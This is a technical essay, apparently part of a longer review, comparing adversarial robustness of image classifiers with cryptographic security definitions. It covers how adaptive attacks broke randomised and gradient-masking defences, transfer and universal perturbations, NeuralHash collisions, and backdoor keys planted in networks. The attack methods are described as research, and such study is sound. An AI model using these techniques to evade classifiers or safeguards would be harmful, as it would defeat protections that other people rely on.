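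Against an adversarially trained network, however, extra steps soon stop helping the attacker, as the figures from Mądry and colleagues show. Against a defence that spoils gradients, extra effort can keep helping for much longer. Zhang and colleagues found that averaging over more random draws helped a great deal up to about 100 draws per step, but not consistently after that. The way a classifier's accuracy changes as the attacker's effort grows is useful evidence about why an attack fails, but accuracy that has levelled off under one method may fall further under a better one.

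Bartoldson and colleagues mention that such costs have led some researchers to doubt whether adversarial training is practical for safeguarding large language models.

### Randomness and secret keys

Designers of randomised defences often hoped that attackers couldn't account for every possible random choice. The resizing defence in the table enlarged each ImageNet picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, giving 12,528 possible combinations. Its designers tested an attack on a few fixed combinations and called an attack over many more "computationally *impossible*".

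Athalye and colleagues attacked the resizing defence without trying every random choice. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so an attacker can draw a few random choices at each step, average their gradients, and follow the result. Averaging over k draws reduces the noise by a factor of √k and takes k times as much computation. Ten draws per step were enough against another randomised defence. Against the resizing defence, the classifier gave the altered images the attacker's chosen label in ten out of ten fresh random draws.

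Randomness can itself cause errors. One of the thirteen defences from 2020, a classifier built around a generative model, was so noisy that it mislabelled an ordinary image 5 to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, submitting the same unaltered image 45 times gives a 90% chance of at least one wrong answer.

These defences draw new random numbers for every image, and the attacker knows the distribution they come from. A secret key, by contrast, stays fixed, and only the defender knows it. In 2020, for example, MaungMaung AprilPyone and Hitoshi Kiya proposed using a secret key to shuffle or encrypt small blocks of an image before a network sees it, both in training and in use. They reported accuracy under attack close to that on unaltered images. But no reduction shows that fooling such a network is as hard as guessing its key, so a long key doesn't guarantee robustness. The transformation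 must preserve enough of the picture for a network to learn from, and an attacker may be able to exploit the structure that remains.

Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence should at least allow for an attacker who knows the network's design and training method and can query it. Cryptography has a similar long-standing rule that a system should stay secure when everything except the key is public. An attacker can see enormous numbers of messages and their encryptions and still learn nothing useful about a cipher's key, whereas a classifier's answers do reveal useful information. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks using only the final label can do as well as gradient attacks if they run for long enough.

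### Transfer between networks

If a network's weights are treated as its secret key, we can measure how much an attacker loses by not having them. Mądry and colleagues trained two copies of their robust CIFAR-10 network from different random starting weights. Attacks computed from one copy's weights cut that copy's accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8%, while attacks computed from the other copy's weights cut it to 64.2%. Hiding the weights saved fewer than half of the images that the direct attack would have fooled. With a cipher, by contrast, finding one copy's key doesn't help an attacker break another copy that differs only in its key.

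Adversarial examples transfer less well between networks that differ more. Examples made on an ordinary version of the network reduced the robust version's accuracy only to about 86%. Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so a defence that survives them may still be very weak. The k-winners-take-all defence had looked strong partly because its designers considered transfer attacks from a separately trained copy to be the strongest black-box test.

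Networks with the same design can also be surprisingly alike. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), a defence picked one of several networks at random for each prediction. When the networks had the same design and ordinary training, plain PGD found adversarial examples that worked on all of them, without any averaging. A more varied group did fool plain PGD, but AutoAttack still broke it. (Gluch and colleagues' transferable attacks have to meet a much stricter standard, since they must work on every defender of a given size and escape detection.)

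### One change for many images

Adding the same small pattern to different images can change the predicted label for most of them, sometimes on several networks. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues computed one such pattern, which they called a universal adversarial perturbation, for each of six ImageNet networks. Each pattern changed no pixel value by more than 10 brightness levels out of 256. Adding it to new photographs changed the network's predicted label for more than three quarters of them. One of the six patterns also changed the predicted label more than half the time on each of the other five networks.

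An attacker can compute the pattern once and then add it to any photograph without running the network again, so repeating the attack takes much less computation. In cryptography, a comparable discovery would be a fixed string that turned most valid signatures into valid signatures on other messages, and nobody would keep using a scheme with that flaw. The pattern's success across photographs suggests that these networks' failures follow a few simple directions that many inputs share, whereas a good cipher's outputs have no regularity an attacker can use.

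### NeuralHash

Apple's NeuralHash is a useful test case because it was a trained network meant to do something close to a cryptographic job. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse among photos uploaded to iCloud. NeuralHash turned each photo into a 96-bit fingerprint to compare with a list of fingerprints of the known images. Unlike SHA-256, it had to give resized or recompressed copies of a photo the same fingerprint, so it couldn't produce an unrelated fingerprint after every small change.

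Within two weeks, a developer found a version of the network in Apple's existing software and published it. Within about a day, someone else posted a meaningless grey image with the same fingerprint as a photo of a dog, and others soon posted more collisions. If NeuralHash had behaved like a random function, matching the fingerprint of a given photo would have taken around 2^96 (8 × 10^28) attempts, and finding any two matching images would have taken around 2^48 (280 trillion).

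Apple replied that this was not the final version. Its plan also included a second, secret fingerprint on its servers, a threshold of about 30 matches before any action was taken, and a human check. The collisions showed that the network was much easier to fool than the length of its fingerprint might suggest, but given these safeguards, they didn't show that an innocent user would get into trouble. How much the second fingerprint would have helped depends on how well collisions transfer between networks, which outsiders couldn't test. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in 2022.

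### Easy attacks on an NP-hard problem

In practice, a few dozen gradient steps usually work for the attacker, although the NP-completeness proofs suggest that the attacker's problem is intractable. Mądry and colleagues had also expected it to be intractable, because it requires maximising a complicated function with many local maxima. Earlier researchers had reached the same conclusion and settled for one-step approximations.

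The two don't contradict each other, since a theorem about the hardest networks doesn't guarantee that any particular network is hard to attack. The networks people train are much easier to attack than the networks in the proofs, plausibly because trainers find the weights by following gradients and a classifier has to respond consistently to broad features of its input. Thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all removed the slope at the smallest scale, but they had to keep it at a larger scale or the network would have stopped recognising anything. Attackers recovered that slope by smoothing or averaging. Nobody has proved that every useful classifier must have such a slope, and gradient search missed the planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench, which shows that a network can have failing inputs without a slope leading to them.

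Attacks fail on 74% of images for the best CIFAR-10 network, either because there are no failing inputs within the perturbation budget or because they exist but are hard to find. The first explanation seems more likely for most of these images. Adversarial training is designed to remove failing inputs, not hide them, and extra computation soon stops helping the attacker. In Marro and Lombardi's experiments on much smaller networks, quick attacks also found adversarial examples almost as close to the original input as the nearest one an exact solver could find. No verifier can yet settle the question for a network as large as the best CIFAR-10 one. But the defences that attackers broke were those that mainly made the search harder, so the experiments give better evidence that some images have no failing inputs nearby than that any image has failing inputs that are infeasible to find.

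## What infeasibility can mean for one fixed network

Images on which known attacks fail may still have failing inputs that nobody has found. If "infeasible to find" means that no efficient program finds these inputs, the claim is false for any network with fixed weights that has even one failing input.

### The stored answer

Suppose a network classifies images of 3,072 bytes, one byte per colour value, and misclassifies an image x′. Then there is a short program that contains the bytes of x′ and prints them in a fraction of a second, without ever failing. A definition that covers all programs includes this one, even if nobody knows which bytes to put in it. A program of one megabyte (a million bytes) has room for about 325 such images.

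Asymptotic definitions guarantee nothing about one fixed network, because they describe a whole family of classifiers. If one member of the family were replaced with a network that is easy to fool, the family would still meet the definition.

NP-completeness has the same limitation, because it concerns an infinite collection of networks and images. For one network and one image, either a failing input lies within the budget or none does, so the correct answer is printed by either a one-line program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no".

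### Printing any failing input, or fooling a fresh image

The stored answer solves the task of printing some failing input, but the security game for classifiers asks for more. There the challenger draws a fresh image x, and the attacker has to produce a failing input within the budget of x. A stored image helps only if x happens to land close to it. If no ball of the permitted size contains more than a share p of the data distribution, a program with N stored images wins by looking them up with probability at most

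N · p.

With 325 images and p at one in a billion, that is about one game in three million. For photographs, p is probably very small at the usual budget of 8/255, because two different photographs hardly ever agree that closely at every pixel. (A collection with many plain black frames would be an exception.)

A claim such as "no program of at most a megabyte that runs for at most an hour beats this network on more than 30% of fresh images" isn't automatically false, but it could still be false because a program can store something more useful than a list of answers. A universal perturbation takes up no more space than one image and can change the label the network gives most photographs. A backdoor key may take up only 32 bytes and work on every image. An honestly trained network might have some other short secret of this kind, and counting how many images a program can store doesn't settle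 whether it does.

Printing any failing input would be a poor test of security in any case, since submitting ordinary images is usually enough to find one.

### The same problem with hash functions

Cryptographers face the same problem with hash functions, because an attacking program can have the answer stored in it. Two colliding inputs for SHA-256 fit into 65 bytes, so a tiny program exists that prints them. *Non-uniformity and Quantum Advice in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2022) concludes that no single fixed hash function is collision-resistant against non-uniform attackers, which may contain precomputed information. The same paper describes non-uniform algorithms as widely believed to be the right model of an attacker. The accepted model therefore rules out collision resistance for any fixed hash function, although people rely on that property every day.

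People who call a fixed hash function collision-resistant mean that no efficient program *known to man* outputs a collision, according to *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2006). The blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance* says the same of SHA-512 and adds that this is hard to express in mathematical notation. A theorem can't easily assume that nobody has yet found such a program.

Finding a hash collision is most like printing any failing input for a classifier, because neither task requires a response to a new input. Fooling a classifier on a fresh image is more like finding a second preimage, where the attacker receives a random string and must find another with the same hash. A stored collision almost never helps with that. Cryptographers still need collision resistance for many purposes, so they have looked for ways to define it.

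### The training seed as a public key

The standard repair replaces the single hash function with a family, in which each key K names one function H_K. An attack program C is then only as good as its success on a random key:

Adv(C) = Pr[ C(K) outputs X ≠ X′ with H_K(X) = H_K(X′) ], with K drawn at random.

The key is public, but stored answers are very unlikely to help because the key is drawn after C is fixed. A one-megabyte program can store about 12,300 keys of 16 bytes, each with a 65-byte collision. If there are 2^128 possible keys, the chance that the program has stored the one drawn is about 2^−114.

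Training already involves something similar. The training program derives its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, from a number called the seed. One could fix the training data and the attack program, then draw a seed, train the network, and give the attacker the seed and the weights. Garg and colleagues' game for learners works in much the same way, since the challenger trains a new classifier every time.

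Rogaway finds the keyed view of SHA-1, an older hash function, unappealing. The American standards institute NIST never said that it had drawn SHA-1 at random from a family, and it isn't clear what the other members would be. This objection is much weaker for networks, because training uses a seed, and anyone with the data and enough computing power can train the other members of the family and attack them.

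The seed would have to be long. Many training programs use 32-bit seeds, which allow about 4.3 billion networks. A list with one failing image for each network would take up 13 terabytes and fit on a few hard disks, although making it would mean training all 4.3 billion.

Even a long seed doesn't stop a stored list from producing some failing input, because networks trained from different seeds can share their errors. Suppose every seed gives a network with an error rate of 5%. For any one of these networks, the chance that it classifies 325 random images correctly is

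0.95^325 ≈ 6 in 100 million.

This is also the share of seeds for which a list of 325 images contains no error, averaged over all possible lists. For at least one list, the share must be no higher than this average. A program of about a megabyte could store that list with the correct labels, run the new network on each image, and print one that it gets wrong. With 32-bit seeds, it would fail on only about 250 of the 4.3 billion networks. The same method doesn't work against keyed hash functions, because a random pair of strings almost never collides.

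For fresh images, the seed helps by preventing the attack program from containing a backdoor key or any other secret specific to one network. It doesn't remove what networks with different seeds have in common, and the transfer experiments showed that they share a lot.

A larger difficulty is that the seed is drawn after the attack program is chosen, so the guarantee is only that each program fails on most seeds. Somebody who has downloaded one network wants to know that every attack program fails on that network. One can get from the first statement to the second by counting programs. There are fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) programs of at most ℓ bits, so if each succeeds on at most a share 2^−(ℓ+1+k) of seeds, at most a share 2^−k of seeds is vulnerable to any of them. But a one-megabyte program has 8 million bits, so covering programs of that size would require each to succeed on at most a share of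 about 2^−8,000,000 of seeds. If the seed is shorter than about 8 million bits, a program that succeeds on even one seed exceeds that limit.

Bernstein and Lange (2013) make a related complaint about families in cryptography in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*. People use AES, not a random member of a family of 2^128 variants, and cryptanalysts have little reason to study the variants. A definition that covers only the family therefore has no direct bearing on AES. The same is true of a published network, which attackers can study for years after the seed is known.

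### Reductions as claims about what people know

Rogaway prefers to keep the single hash function and change what theorems say about it. He distinguishes three ways to state that a protocol is secure if its hash function is:

- Existential: if an effective attack on the protocol exists, then an effective collision-finder exists.
- Code-constructive: if you know an effective attack on the protocol, then you know an effective collision-finder.
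- Black-box: if you possess effective means of attacking the protocol, then you possess effective means of finding collisions. The means could be a sealed device whose workings you don't understand.

The existential version is worthless for a single hash function, because a collision-finder exists whether or not anyone can attack the protocol. The other two versions are still meaningful because they require the theorem to supply a procedure that turns an attack on the protocol into a collision-finder.

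His first example is a signature scheme that hashes a message and then signs the hash. Suppose somebody has a program A that forges signatures in this scheme. The collision-finder C works as follows:

1. It generates a pair of keys and runs A on the public one.
2. Whenever A asks for a signature on a message, C hashes the message, signs the hash and keeps a record of both.
3. When A produces its forgery, C hashes the forged message and looks for the same hash in its records. If it finds one, it has two different messages with the same hash.

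If there is no match, A has produced a valid signature on a hash that nobody signed. A second program, B, uses this to forge a signature in the inner scheme, the one that signs the hashes. The success probabilities therefore satisfy

Adv(B) + Adv(C) ≥ Adv(A).

Anyone who can forge signatures today can run B and C to break the inner scheme or find a collision today. This result doesn't require a definition of collision resistance. Rogaway points out that such a result is useful even if the underlying problem eventually turns out to be easy. If people need another hundred years to learn how to factor huge numbers, a signature scheme with an explicit reduction from factoring is safe for those hundred years.

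Garg and colleagues' proof for signed inputs has this form, since their forger runs the attacker on an input it has prepared. For an ordinary image classifier, a comparable theorem would supply a procedure that turns any successful attack on the network into, for example, a program that factors large numbers. It is hard to see how this would work. Because the weights are fixed, the number to be factored could be encoded only in the input photograph. That photograph would have to look like a random draw from the data, because an attacker who succeeds on ordinary photographs may fail on unusual ones. Any small change that fooled the network would also have to reveal the factors.

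One could instead put the hard problem into the weights, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did when they hid a lattice problem in a network's random features. Their reduction shows only that the backdoor is hard to detect. Gradient search might still find plenty of failing inputs without using the backdoor.

A reduction from factoring to attacking an ordinarily trained network would be very surprising, because gradient search fools such networks on practically every test image, and the reduction would turn that search into a fast factoring program. For the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, a reduction would have to apply only to attackers who win more than about 26% of games, since known attacks already win that many. No such reduction appears in the 2026 review by Gluch and colleagues.

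Bernstein and Lange doubt that Rogaway's approach avoids the problem of the stored answer, because he never defines "explicitly given". If it means that the program appears somewhere in the proof, one can write a proof with about 2^511 cases, one for every pair of 257-bit strings with values up to 2^256. In each case, if SHA-256 collides on the pair, C is the program that prints it. One of the cases must apply, so the proof is valid, and it would "prove" the security of a completely broken protocol. Limiting the length of the proof doesn't help, because each case makes a short proof on its own, and at least one of these is correct, although nobody knows which.

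Writing the reduction into the theorem does solve the problem, as they accept, because anyone who reads the theorem then has the program. They object that theorems become unwieldy and that some standard proofs no longer fit. This is serious for people who want to rewrite the literature on provable security. It would matter much less for a classifier, because nobody has yet programmed and run even one such reduction for natural photographs.

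But explicit reductions only transfer confidence from one problem to another. Rogaway says his paper gives no guidance on how to recognise or build hash functions for which people will not find collisions.

### Limiting output by program length

Bitansky, Kalai and Paneth (2018), in *Multi-Collision Resistance*, also keep a single hash function without a key. Their definition allows an attacker to have stored collisions but limits how many colliding inputs it can produce. An efficient program with ζ bits of stored information can't output more than K inputs that all have the same hash, where K grows only polynomially with ζ and the security parameter. A one-megabyte program could store about 30,000 strings of 33 bytes with the same hash, and it would break the function only by printing vastly more than that.

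A hash function can resist ordinary collision attacks and still fail this definition. SHA-256 reads a message in 64-byte blocks and carries a 256-bit state from one block to the next. From any state, there are two different blocks that lead to the same next state. A program could store 30 such pairs, each starting from the state the previous pair leads to, in 3,840 bytes. Choosing one block from each pair then gives 2^30 (about a billion) long messages with the same hash. (Antoine Joux described this method in 2004 as a way to find many collisions with little more work than finding one.) So the definition makes sense for functions with short inputs, but SHA-256 on long messages fails it.

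The stored pairs resemble a universal perturbation because both hold little information but produce far more answers than they could store. A limit on output therefore distinguishes such attacks from lists of stored answers. For a classifier, one would have to count failing inputs near different, correctly classified images. Otherwise one stored failing image could count many times, because changing a few of its lowest bits usually produces another failing image.

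With that rule, a one-megabyte program would be allowed a few hundred failing inputs, or a small multiple of that. Even the best CIFAR-10 network would exceed this limit, because attacks succeed on about a fifth of all images and the supply of images is practically unlimited. The share of fresh images on which an attacker can fool the network is therefore a more useful measure than the number of failing inputs, and drawing fresh images already makes stored lists of failing inputs nearly useless.

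### The cost of finding an attack

Concrete definitions of security depend on how they measure the attacker's resources. In the 1990s, cryptographers noticed that a program could contain an enormous table of answers, so they began to count the program's length as well as its running time. Bernstein and Lange show that this isn't enough, because neither number includes the work of finding the program.

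Their example of NIST P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, shows how much this matters. Breaking it means recovering a secret number from a public point on the curve. The standard attack takes about 2^128 steps. It follows walks from point to point, using a rule that depends only on the current point, so two walks that meet stay together from then on. An attacker with unlimited time to prepare could do better:

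1. In advance, follow about 2^85 walks of about 2^85 steps each, all from points whose secret numbers are known, and store where each walk ends.
2. Given a target, start a new walk from it. Within about 2^86 steps, it has a good chance of running into one of the old walks.
3. The new walk then ends at a stored point, and comparing the two walks reveals the secret number.

By the usual definition, P-256 therefore offers only about 86 bits of security instead of 128. But the preparation takes about 2^170 steps, some four trillion times as many as the standard attack. Bernstein and Lange stress that the attack is no threat to users, and they conclude that the definition is wrong because it counts an attack that no one can carry out as feasible.

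The stored information need not contain answers. One proposed attack distinguishes AES's output from that of a random permutation by appending a fixed 24-byte string to two blocks of output and hashing the result to a single bit. A random string has about a 2^−189 chance of giving an advantage of at least 2^−61. There are 2^192 such strings, so about eight should work. Finding one by the best known method would take about 2^189 tries, each requiring 2^128 hashes. A trained network could have similar strings that fool it on many images, and a similar argument might prove that they exist without helping anyone find them.

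Bernstein and Lange argue that ignoring preparation is risky even though it overestimates the attacker. The overestimate differs between systems, so it can lead users to pick the weaker one. They also argue that spreading the preparation over many targets doesn't justify ignoring it. With 2^40 targets, the preparation for P-256 still comes to 2^130 steps per target, which is more than attacking each one separately.

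For neural networks, the second reply is much stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker uses 10^18 operations to train a program that fools a network, and that the program reduces the work per image from 10^13 operations to 10^10. After about 100,000 images, the program has saved as many operations as its training used, and a popular online service may classify that many images in minutes. A claim about a network should therefore explicitly limit the attacker's preparation and set the limit high.

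Bernstein and Lange recommend two changes to the definition. The first measures the resources an attack uses as chip area multiplied by time, which penalizes huge tables and removes the advantage of preparation against P-256. The second requires that a small program B print the attack program A using reasonable resources. A system's insecurity is then A's highest probability of success over all B and A within stated limits.

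This excludes the 24-byte string, since nobody knows a small and fast program that finds it. But a program could contain the string, so the limit on B's size has to be smaller than the string, or the definition has to count only larger strings and better attacks. They acknowledge that the definition doesn't cover collisions in SHA-512 for the same reason, since B can contain the collision. They suggest that it works for hash outputs of about a megabyte or more. B can easily contain a 3,072-byte failing image or a backdoor key. For classifiers, the change therefore helps only against attacks that need a lot of stored information, and a claim of infeasibility still has to exclude anyone who holds a key.

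They defend the limit on B by arguing that people find attacks, and that a person is comparable to a fairly small chip by the standards of code-breaking. But they note that people working together have already written software of several gigabytes. They also allow longer chains, in which a small program prints a larger one that prints the attack. Such a chain would cover an AI system that searches for attacks, if the program that trained it counts as the first link.

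A usable claim about one network might read as follows. An attacker has the weights but took no part in the training. They may use 10^22 operations in advance, 10^16 on each photograph, and a terabyte of memory. Using any method that people can find within those limits, they fool the network on at most 30% of fresh photographs. The phrase "that people can find" is still vague, but the rest is precise enough for somebody to refute the claim by exceeding 30% within the same limits.

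### Gradient search stores no answers

None of these difficulties explains why so many claims of robustness have failed. The attacks that broke the defences of 2018 and 2020 were programs that people wrote and ran, not hypothetical ones with unknown contents.

Gradient search counts as a legitimate attack however one repairs the definition. Projected gradient descent, for example, needs only a few dozen lines of code. Its inputs are the weights and a photograph, and the code contains no information about any particular network. Drawing the training seed after fixing the program doesn't rule out the attack, because the program computes new gradients for whatever network it gets. Gilmer and colleagues found nearby errors in some sixty separately trained networks. Their attack can also be run on a fresh input, needs no preparation and fits within any reasonable limit on program length.

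Adaptive attacks need more human work, which is a form of preparation. That work is evidently feasible, because researchers used adaptive attacks to break thirteen defences in 2020.

The stored answer therefore matters mainly for claims that have survived testing. Suppose a network resists every known attack on 74% of photographs. If any failing inputs exist for it, so does a program that prints them, but knowing this gives nobody a way to fool the network on a new photograph. A more important concern is that there may be a short, general attack that people could find but haven't yet, and no definition rules that out. Cryptographers face the same uncertainty about SHA-256, but many people have tried to break it for more than twenty years, whereas people usually study a network for only a few weeks before a better one replaces it.

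### A definite answer that is too costly to compute

Exact statements about a finished network are either true or false. One such statement is that no perturbation within a budget of 8/255 changes the network's label for a particular photograph. Each of the photograph's 3,072 values can take up to 17 different levels, so there are up to 17^3,072, or about 10^3,780, permitted images. The network gives each one a definite label. Nobody can check them one by one, but a verifier can sometimes prove that they all get the same label without listing them.

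The infeasibility claim is also either true or false once the data distribution and the limit on circuit size are fixed, because the network's computational risk is then an exact number. No one could find this number by trying every circuit, because 1,000 gates can be wired to the 24,576 bits of an image in more than 2^28,000 ways, and a useful attack needs far more than 1,000 gates.

No equivalent of a verifier is available here. One would have to prove that every circuit below a certain size fails, and the known methods for proving such things are very weak. For two decades, the best general lower bound for an explicitly described function was about five AND or OR gates per input bit. For this image, that comes to roughly 123,000 gates, which is less work than running even a small network once. Garg and colleagues proved that any gap between bounded and unbounded attackers implies hard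 problems, but their theorem is asymptotic, so it doesn't rule out an unconditional proof for a single network. Still, proving that fooling one network takes even a second of computing would need much stronger methods than those behind the gate bound, unless the proof showed that no failing input exists.
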